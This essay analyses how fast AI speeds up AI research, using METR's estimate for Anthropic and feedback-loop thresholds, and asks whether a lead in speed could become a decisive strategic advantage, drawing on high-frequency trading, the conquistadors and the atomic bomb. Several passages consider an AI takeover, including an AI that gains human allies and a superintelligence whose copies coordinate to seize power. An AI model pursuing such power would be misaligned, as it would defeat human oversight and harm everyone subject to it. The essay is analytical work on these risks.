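More speed would not have prevented the two agents from failing. Both finished with hours to spare and had spent less than half of their money. They gave up their most ambitious aims within the first ten hours and never fundamentally changed their approach. They asked other AI systems to review their drafts dozens of times, and none of the reviews recommended acceptance. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats. A second attempt at one of the questions, with GPT-5.6 Sol, failed in much the same ways.

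Two papers are very little evidence, and the reviewers, who knew that an AI had written the papers, may have preferred their own approach. Kirgis and colleagues had reason to choose these reviewers, because an ordinary acceptance or rejection would have meant less. When two NeurIPS committees judged the same submissions, they disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions. Anthropic and OpenAI have since released stronger models, but the failures were in judgement, where Anthropic says people still have the advantage.

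### Fifty-two times and less than twice

In the newest measurement, METR, the organisation behind RE-Bench, studied the whole of Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. It had access to information on training and computing capacity and to results from unreleased models, and it interviewed staff. Diario Popular's *Anthropic acelera casi al doble el desarrollo de sus modelos* reports that METR concluded Anthropic's models had improved about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the year and a half before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI in research, and said that growth in computing power didn't explain it.

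In September, Anthropic had said it saw no sustained doubling of its progress due to AI. The two findings are consistent, because if AI accounts for 80% of the extra 0.9, it has made progress about 1.7 times as fast, which is less than double.

METR's figure is very uncertain, with a range of 1.3 to 3 when METR allows for more than statistical error. The index it used covers tasks that are easy to check, where AI may be improving fastest, and progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful, for confidentiality, so readers have to trust METR more than usual.

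The 52-fold gain on one task and the gain of less than twofold overall measure different things. The first is how much faster a small program ran after Claude rewrote it. As Anthropic says, that figure depends heavily on how inefficient the program was to begin with, and it doesn't mean real training has become 52 times as fast. Engineers have already spent years improving the code that trains large models. If that code uses half of what the chips can do, it can become at most twice as fast on the same chips.

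Suppose, though, that Claude really did make one kind of research work 52 times as fast. If that work took up half of all research time, research as a whole would speed up by

$$\frac{1}{0.5+0.5/52}\approx 1.96$$

If the task took up a fifth of research time, a 52-fold speedup on it would make research 1.24 times as fast overall. That is only about 8% faster than with a 3-fold speedup, which would already save most of the time spent on the task.

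Much of the remaining time is spent waiting for people. Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?* reports a study of Anthropic's workforce, which found that agents working with an employee spend about 80% of each session waiting for instructions, decisions or approval. If people respond no faster, an agent that thought a thousand times as fast would shorten such a session by at most a fifth. Employees get round this by running many agents at once, but then they struggle to attend to them all. NDTV's *Entry-Level Tech Hiring Is Slowing At Anthropic. Its Report Explains Why* quotes an engineer who described "an army of Claudes", all asking for attention. The share of sessions spent setting up and supervising agents rose from 10% in autumn 2025 to 22% in spring 2026.

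The same problem explains why counts of code overstate progress. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer at Anthropic added 8 times as much code per day as in 2024. The company says this almost certainly overstates the real gain, and that human review of code has become a new bottleneck. In a poll of 130 research staff in March, the median answer was that Mythos Preview let them produce about 4 times as much as they would without AI. Even if that was true of each person's own work, the company still had to wait for experiments, training runs and decisions.

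### How strong the loop is

Going from one speed to a higher one isn't an explosion. For that, the gains have to keep producing further gains without extra people or chips. Cunningham and colleagues estimate how far the loop is from that point by multiplying three numbers:

$$\text{return to research}\times\text{research effort per unit of ability}\times\text{ability per unit of efficiency}>1$$

They put the first number at 1, because efficiency and research effort have grown at about the same rate. They measure ability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. Doubling training efficiency adds about 4.5 points on that index, which makes the third number 6.5 in their units. The loop therefore sustains itself if each extra point raises research productivity by at least 1/6.5, or about 15%.

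To estimate how much each point has actually helped engineers, they compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. They assumed that Claude 3.7 Sonnet hardly helped. For the later period, they used the fourfold gain from Anthropic's poll, though they think that figure is very likely too high. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, compounded. They conclude that the feedback is "not currently strong enough" for a self-sustaining acceleration, but that it seems to be getting stronger.

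A loop below the threshold still multiplies gains. At 9% instead of 15%, each gain produces a further gain 60% as large. The total is 1 + 0.6 + 0.36 and so on, or 2.5 times the original gain. A rough doubling of Anthropic's progress, as METR found, is therefore not by itself a sign that the loop has taken off. The 2.5 and METR's figure are both too rough for their agreement to prove much.

The conclusion that the loop is too weak is also fragile, because the 9% is an average over 16 points and the loop depends on the value of the next one. If all of a fourfold gain came in the last eight points, each of those added about 19%, which is above the threshold. If the true gain over those eight points was only twofold, each added about 9%.

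The threshold could be wrong too. Cunningham and colleagues use an estimate that efficiency triples every year, but they also list an estimate by Anson Ho of Epoch AI that all kinds of software improvement together bring a tenfold gain every year. With that figure and the same growth in research effort, the threshold falls to about 7%, and the loop would already be strong enough.

In a note for METR (2026), Cunningham and Whitfill call the calibration "very loose". They find no overwhelming evidence for any particular bottleneck and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration. In a small METR survey in August 2025, the median expert gave a 20% chance that growth in effective computing power (chips multiplied by the efficiency of software) would triple by 2029, and the median superforecaster gave 8%.

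Even if the loop crosses the threshold, it may not stay above it. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to be much better at some parts of AI research, especially those where a computer can check the result, than at others. Those parts would improve quickly until the others limited progress, and the acceleration would fade unless AI learned to do the remaining parts too. AI might also get better rapidly at research on algorithms, mathematics and programming but slowly at work that is harder to check. Good data could also run short, although AI can help produce some kinds.

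Companies can relieve some of these shortages with money. Better AI brings in more revenue, which pays for more chips, data and researchers, and these make AI better again. This larger loop depends on construction as well as software. Local opposition stopped at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026, and developers have cancelled about $85 billion worth of projects in three years. A faster AI researcher could help design the next data centre, but construction would still have to wait for planning permission.

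## When a lead in speed becomes decisive

Suppose one company speeds up its AI research first and pulls away from its rivals. It could end up with what Bostrom calls a decisive strategic advantage. *Superintelligence 7* (KatjaGrace, 2014), another part of the reading-group guide to his book, gives his definition as "a level of technological and other advantages sufficient for complete world domination". The term "decisive lead" is slightly broader and means an advantage so large that rivals can no longer stop its holder from getting its way.

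Fast thinking doesn't produce such a lead by itself. At least three other things have to be true:

- The lead lasts long enough for its holder to use it.
- Rivals can't copy, steal or buy what the leader has.
- The leader can turn ideas into physical or economic power, such as weapons, money or control of computer networks.

For a lead to be decisive, one party also has to hold it. KatjaGrace notes that AI systems could together be far more capable than all of humanity without giving anyone a decisive lead, if different people control different copies. Control of new technology is usually spread out in this way. Electric motors, for example, do much more work than human muscles, but they have millions of owners.

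### What a four-month lead is worth

In the past races Bostrom looked at, the leading project was typically a few months to a few years ahead of the next. Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models, which anyone can download, had trailed the best closed models by an average of four months since January.

Suppose a company with a four-month lead finds a way to do research ten times as fast. Its rival gets to the same point four months later and speeds up by the same factor. Measured in months of progress at the old pace, with zero as the point where research speeds up, the race looks like this:

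| Months since the leader sped up | Leader's progress | Rival's progress | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −4 | 4 |
| 2 | 20 | −2 | 22 |
| 4 | 40 | 0 | 40 |
| 8 | 80 | 40 | 40 |

By the calendar, the rival is four months behind throughout. But the same four months now hold 40 months of progress instead of four. Once both companies have sped up,

$$\text{gap in technology}=\text{lead in calendar time}\times\text{speedup of research}$$

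The speedups in this comparison apply to research as a whole, including experiments. At the 1.9-fold speedup METR estimated for Anthropic, a four-month lead amounts to less than eight months of progress at the old pace. At a 100-fold speedup, it would amount to 33 years. If the leader keeps accelerating, the gap in progress keeps growing even if the rival stays four months behind. For this reason, Bostrom thought a project could start its takeoff just after the leader and still be far less capable when the leader reached superintelligence.

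Whether 40 months is a lot depends on the technology. In AI, it is slightly more than the time between GPT-4 and GPT-5.5, which clearly differ in capability. But air forces fly the same fighter planes for 30 years or more, so an air force with planes three years newer than its enemy's has no great advantage from that alone. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues that AI is likely to drive a century of technological progress in less than a decade. That is a speedup of a little over ten, so even on this forecast a four-month lead amounts to only three or four years of progress. For a lead to amount to decades, either the speedup would have to be much larger or the rival would have to be years behind.

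### How long the lead really is

The measured lead depends on which tests you use. CAISI (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open Chinese model. On the tests its developer had reported, the model matched American models that were about two months old. On CAISI's own set, which includes tests that aren't public, it was about eight months behind. *How far behind are open models* found a similar difference across 17 benchmarks, with open models 4 to 6 months behind on public tests and 8 to 10 months behind on private ones. Developers can train for public tests, intentionally or not, so the larger figures are probably more accurate.

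All these estimates measure past gaps. OpenAI's o1-preview reached certain scores in September 2024 and DeepSeek's R1 matched them in January 2025, so that gap was 4.3 months. Nobody can measure how long it will take to match today's best model until another model has matched it. If a leading company had sped up its research tenfold last month, these figures wouldn't show it yet. They also cover only models that outsiders can test, and companies have better ones that they haven't released.

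However, a lead is decisive only if it holds over the closest rival, and the leading labs are closer to each other than to open models. In Epoch AI's figures for spring 2026, the best models from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic were within about three points of each other on the Epoch Capabilities Index, with overlapping margins of error. Open models trailed by eight points.

Claims that a lead has disappeared need the same care. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) notes that in May Dario Amodei put China 6 to 12 months behind in the most dangerous cyber capabilities, and that ten weeks later the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, which rivalled the best American models on key benchmarks. But K3 was well behind when UK AISI / CAISI (2026), a joint team from the British and American institutes, tested its hacking skills. In a simulated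 attack on a company network, K3 completed 17 of 32 steps on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. In another test with 41 software flaws, those models gained full control of the target in about half the cases, and K3 never did.

So a few months can separate a model that can't do something from one that can do it half the time. Most estimates of the lead in hacking are also a few months. The British institute, quoted in the newsletter Import AI (2026), put open models 4 to 7 months behind, down from 6 to 10 months for most of 2025. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a later estimate, from October, of 6 to 7 months.

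### How rivals catch up

Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) looks at how a company with a tenth of the leader's computing power could compete. A gap that large is realistic, since in 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing as the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. The smaller company can try to invent better methods, copy the leader's, or learn from the leader's models.

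A poorer company probably won't catch up by inventing, because the richer company also has excellent researchers and can run more experiments. Copying is easier than inventing, partly because people who know that something is possible have a better idea of where to look. Academics came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2 within seven months of its release, and several companies built reasoning models within months of OpenAI's first. But even a company that learned every secret on the day of a release would have to train its own model. If that took three months, the leader would have made three more months of progress by then.

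The third method is distillation, in which a follower trains its own model on a large amount of text generated by the leader's model. DeepSeek's R1 has 671 billion parameters and uses 37 billion of them for each token. DeepSeek distilled it into smaller models. One with 32 billion parameters scored 72.6% on AIME problems, compared with R1's 79.8%, and one with 1.5 billion scored 28.9%. Epoch AI guesses, with low confidence, that distillation cuts the computing a follower needs several-fold, but not tenfold.

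A leader can make distillation harder by keeping its best model to itself. If the model also speeds up the company's own research, this could lengthen the lead considerably, because rivals could no longer use it for theirs. But the company earns nothing from a model it doesn't sell, and it needs the money for chips. KatjaGrace compares this with the invention of writing. A lone inventor would have done better to share writing than to keep it secret in the hope of seizing power, because writing is of little use to someone whose friends can't read.

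Theft could end a lead much faster than any of these methods. A rival that stole the weights of the leader's model could run it the same day if it had enough chips. A shortage of chips would then be the main thing keeping the rival behind, which is one reason American restrictions on selling chips to China matter so much.

### Races that only the fastest can win

In some contests any lead is enough, whether a few hours or ten years. On 14 February 1876, lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray both filed papers for a telephone at the US patent office, and Bell got the patent.

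Economists have measured this effect most precisely in high-frequency trading, in which computers buy and sell shares within tiny fractions of a second. *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race* (Budish, Cramton and Shim, 2015) examines brief gaps between the prices of a futures contract in Chicago and a fund in New York, which both follow the same index of American shares. When the futures price jumps, the fund is briefly too cheap, and the first trader to buy it makes a nearly certain profit.

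The Richmond Fed's *Research Spotlight* reports that the typical opportunity of this kind lasted 97 milliseconds in 2005 and only 7 by 2011, but was just as profitable. Traders had all become about 14 times as fast, so whoever came first still made the same amount. One company spent about $300 million on a straighter cable between Chicago and the New York area, which cut the round trip from 16 milliseconds to 13, but microwave links were soon faster still.

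The losers include ordinary investors. Imagine a dealer who offers to sell a share for $10.01 when news arrives that makes it worth $10.03. The dealer rushes to cancel the offer while ten other traders rush to accept it. If all eleven are equally fast, the dealer cancels in time only one time in eleven and otherwise loses two cents. To cover these losses, dealers charge everybody slightly more. Everyone in this race has the same information, and the profit exists only because the exchange handles orders one at a time.

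Aquilina, Budish and O’Neill (2022), in *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading “Arms Race”*, measured the races directly, using London Stock Exchange records that include orders that arrived too late. A large company's shares had about one race per minute. Races most often lasted 5 to 10 millionths of a second, in which light travels 1.5 to 3 kilometres. They made up about a fifth of all trading, and six firms won more than 80% of them. The races added about 0.5 basis points to the cost of trading, or 50 cents on a $10,000 trade. Aquilina and colleagues estimate that the stakes are about $5 billion a year across the world's stock markets.

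A person needs about a fifth of a second to react to a signal, which is at least 20,000 times as long as one of these races, so people can't compete. The machines' advantage is larger than the 10,000-fold speedup that Yudkowsky and Soares describe. Yet the firms that own the machines share a few billion dollars a year and have no special power over anyone else, and the economy gains very little from having prices correct a few milliseconds sooner. These races show that a huge lead in speed can completely decide a contest and still win nothing beyond the prize. They don't show what equally fast thinking could do, because the machines are fast only at a simple reaction.

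Rules can also remove the reward for being fastest. Budish and colleagues propose that exchanges collect all the orders that arrive within, say, a tenth of a second and match them in a single auction. The best price would then win, and arriving a microsecond earlier would gain a trader almost nothing. A stock exchange can adopt such a rule because traders have to use the exchange, but countries at war have no comparable authority over them.

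### Turning ideas into power

Coming second is no disaster with most useful inventions. A farmer who buys a tractor ten years after his neighbour probably gets a better one. In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that useful inventions also spread slowly. They expect the economic effects of AI to depend on how fast people and organisations change how they work, which they say has historically taken decades.

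Their best example is electricity. Factory owners first replaced the steam engine in the basement with one large electric motor and gained little. The large gains came about 40 years after the first power stations, when owners gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the whole factory around the flow of work.

AI has spread faster than that, but far from instantly. The US Census Bureau's survey of businesses found that just under 4% were using AI to produce goods or services in late 2023 and about 9% by mid-2025, and the share has risen since. A survey of more than 2,000 Americans, listed in Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, found in April 2026 that half of employed AI users used it for their jobs. That figure excludes workers who don't use AI, and using a chatbot for a task such as improving an email doesn't mean the company has reorganised.

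Many companies don't want the most advanced model. Raffi Krikorian, Mozilla's chief technology officer, told Axios that using one for everyday work is like "driving a Ferrari to Whole Foods", and that cheaper models can cost up to 50 times less. If customers take years to adopt a technology and rivals take months to copy it, the leader will capture only a small part of its value before facing competition.

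In the same reading-group guide, the AI researcher Paul Christiano estimated that a small team starting with a budget of $1 billion would need to become something like 10,000 times as productive to outcompete the rest of the world. That would make it equivalent to a $10 trillion economy, still only a modest fraction of the world's. A small group with better technology will usually do further research more slowly than everyone else combined, so the rest of the world overtakes it.

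Whether a lead in speed is decisive depends on how well many researchers can replace fast ones. A group with 1% of the world's researchers, all thinking ten times as fast, does only about a tenth as much thinking as everyone else. But if research output grows in proportion to speed and only with the square root of the number of researchers, because they duplicate each other's work, the group's output is 10 × √0.01 = 1, about as much as the rest of the world's. A company would then need far less than Christiano's 10,000-fold gain to dominate research, though it would still have to sell what it discovered or build it.

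A reader objected that a group doesn't need to outproduce the whole world if it can overpower the world's armies or steal what others produce. Christiano replied that theft works only for someone who is better at it than everybody else is at preventing it. He thought governments were more likely to seize a dominant company's factories than the company was to steal from them. But he allowed that if AI research suddenly became the most valuable activity, a company with 0.01% of the world's resources could suddenly end up with 90%.

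Hacking is the fastest way to turn thought into power because it requires no factory or customers. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that the open model GLM-5.3 could read security fixes for Firefox that were public but hadn't reached users yet, work out which flaws they repaired, and write attacks on those flaws. It succeeded for six Firefox releases, for roughly $1,000 each. The attacker only has to finish before users get the update, so speed decides whether the attack works. But GLM-5.3 is months behind the best closed models, so the leader isn't the only one with this ability.

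Institutions that respond slowly can also help whoever is ahead. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* illustrates this by imagining the last hundred years compressed into ten years. The first atomic bomb falls on Hiroshima three months after the Manhattan Project begins, and the Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the real negotiations, wrote that if they had been forced to decide within 24 hours, they would probably have made a different and much riskier choice.

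People wouldn't think any faster in such a decade. It would be like living through a normal century of technological change while awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. A government that takes two years to pass a law would face 20 years' worth of new technology in that time. The essay therefore recommends that countries prevent extreme concentrations of power in advance, for example by spreading data centres and chip production across several democracies.

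### Hanson against Yudkowsky

The economist Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky have argued since 2008 about whether one project could get far ahead of everyone else. Muehlhauser (2016), in *Hanson on intelligence explosion, from Age of Em*, reproduces a short version of Hanson's case. Hanson rejects a scenario that he says reminds him of a comic-book villain's plan. In it, a small team with tiny resources finds a powerful new design for AI and keeps it secret. The design helps the team's AI find further improvements until, within days to months, it is better at innovation or theft than the rest of the world combined.

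His main objection is that no such design is likely to exist. He writes that in 60 years of AI research, a system's overall architecture had mattered only modestly, and progress in algorithms seemed to follow progress in hardware. He thinks minds, like cities and economies, work well because of many good details rather than one clever plan. If progress consists of thousands of small improvements by many people, a single team can find only a few and has to get the rest from others.

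Yudkowsky's favourite counterexample is the human brain. It is only about three times the size of a chimpanzee's and built in much the same way, but humans have been to the Moon. He concludes that a modest improvement in a mind can have enormous effects. Hanson replies that humans beat other primates mainly because they could share culture. He thinks a small difference in brains let people pass on what they had learned, and knowledge then built up over thousands of generations. If he is right, an AI trained on human writing wouldn't get a second jump from the same cause, because it already has that accumulated knowledge.

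Events since 2016 have supported parts of both cases. Hanson seems to have underestimated how much architecture matters. Google researchers published the transformer design in 2017, almost all leading language models now use it, and its advantage over older designs grows with the amount of computing. But because Google published the design, its competitors benefited at least as much as it did. The leading projects are also nothing like a small team with tiny resources.

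Yudkowsky can fairly answer that all this happened while people were still doing most of the research. He and Hanson disagree about what happens once an AI can improve itself, and that depends on whether AI research accelerates itself. Hanson's argument also doesn't rule out a large company or a country taking a decisive lead, because a project with a tenth of the world's AI chips would need a much smaller advantage than a team in a basement.

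### Conquistadors and atomic bombs

In the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that groups of people have repeatedly used "relatively small advantages" in science, technology and planning to dominate others. They give the Spanish conquistadors as an example. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 soldiers and captured the Aztec capital two years later. In 1532, Francisco Pizarro captured the Inca emperor with 168 men.

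Cortés and Pizarro both had a lot of help. The Aztecs drove Cortés out of their capital in 1520 and killed hundreds of his men. When he came back to besiege the city, tens of thousands of local allies fought beside him, many of them from Tlaxcala, an old enemy of the Aztecs. By then smallpox had swept through the city and killed the new emperor. An epidemic had probably killed the previous Inca emperor too, and Pizarro arrived just after the civil war over the succession. Even so, the last Inca stronghold held out until 1572.

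The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, commenting on KatjaGrace's post, accepts the point about allies but argues that an AI could find human allies too, and that its takeover might look like a war between human factions with the AI advising one of them. This is a good reply, because Cortés exploited divisions he had only just learned about, and a mind better at understanding people might do the same. But it doesn't address smallpox, which gave the Spaniards an unplanned advantage.

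The word "small" is harder to defend. The Spaniards had no better brains than the Aztecs and thought no faster, but they had steel, guns, horses and ocean-going ships, while the Aztecs made their blades from volcanic glass. People in western Asia had been making iron tools for more than 2,500 years by then. The conquest shows what a very large gap in technology can do, with luck and allies, but it is weak evidence about what a gap of 40 months would do.

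Invaders with better technology also sometimes failed, though the successes are easier to remember. Norse settlers reached North America around the year 1000 with iron weapons and soon gave up. In southern Chile, the Mapuche learned to fight on horseback, adopting the most useful part of Spanish military technology before the Spanish could defeat them. They destroyed the Spanish towns south of the Biobío River after 1598 and kept their independence for more than 200 years.

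In the Gulf War of 1991, the gap in technology was closer to one generation of weapons. An American-led coalition destroyed much of Iraq's army in six weeks and lost only a few hundred soldiers. The political scientist Stephen Biddle argued in 1996 that technology alone couldn't explain this. Iraqi crews had piled loose sand around their tanks, which didn't stop shells and showed the enemy where to aim. He thought the newer weapons were so deadly because the Iraqis made mistakes like this. A moderate lead may therefore be decisive only against a careless opponent.

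The atomic bomb is probably the closest parallel to a sudden lead in one very powerful technology. The United States was the only country with the bomb from 1945 to 1949, but it could not keep the Soviet Union from taking control of Eastern Europe or blockading Berlin. It had only about 50 bombs in mid-1948, and the Soviet Union had a huge army and had already survived losing much of its territory and industry to Germany. Soviet spies also shortened the lead, and the first Soviet bomb closely followed an American design.

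This was partly restraint, since American leaders could have attacked Soviet cities while only the United States had atomic bombs, and chose not to. Bostrom thinks a superintelligence with a decisive lead would be more likely than a human group to use it. People are usually unwilling to risk everything they have for a chance at more, and members of a human group may not trust each other or follow orders. An AI might have goals that make it more willing to take the risk, and if it ran as many copies of itself, the copies might cooperate more reliably than people do.
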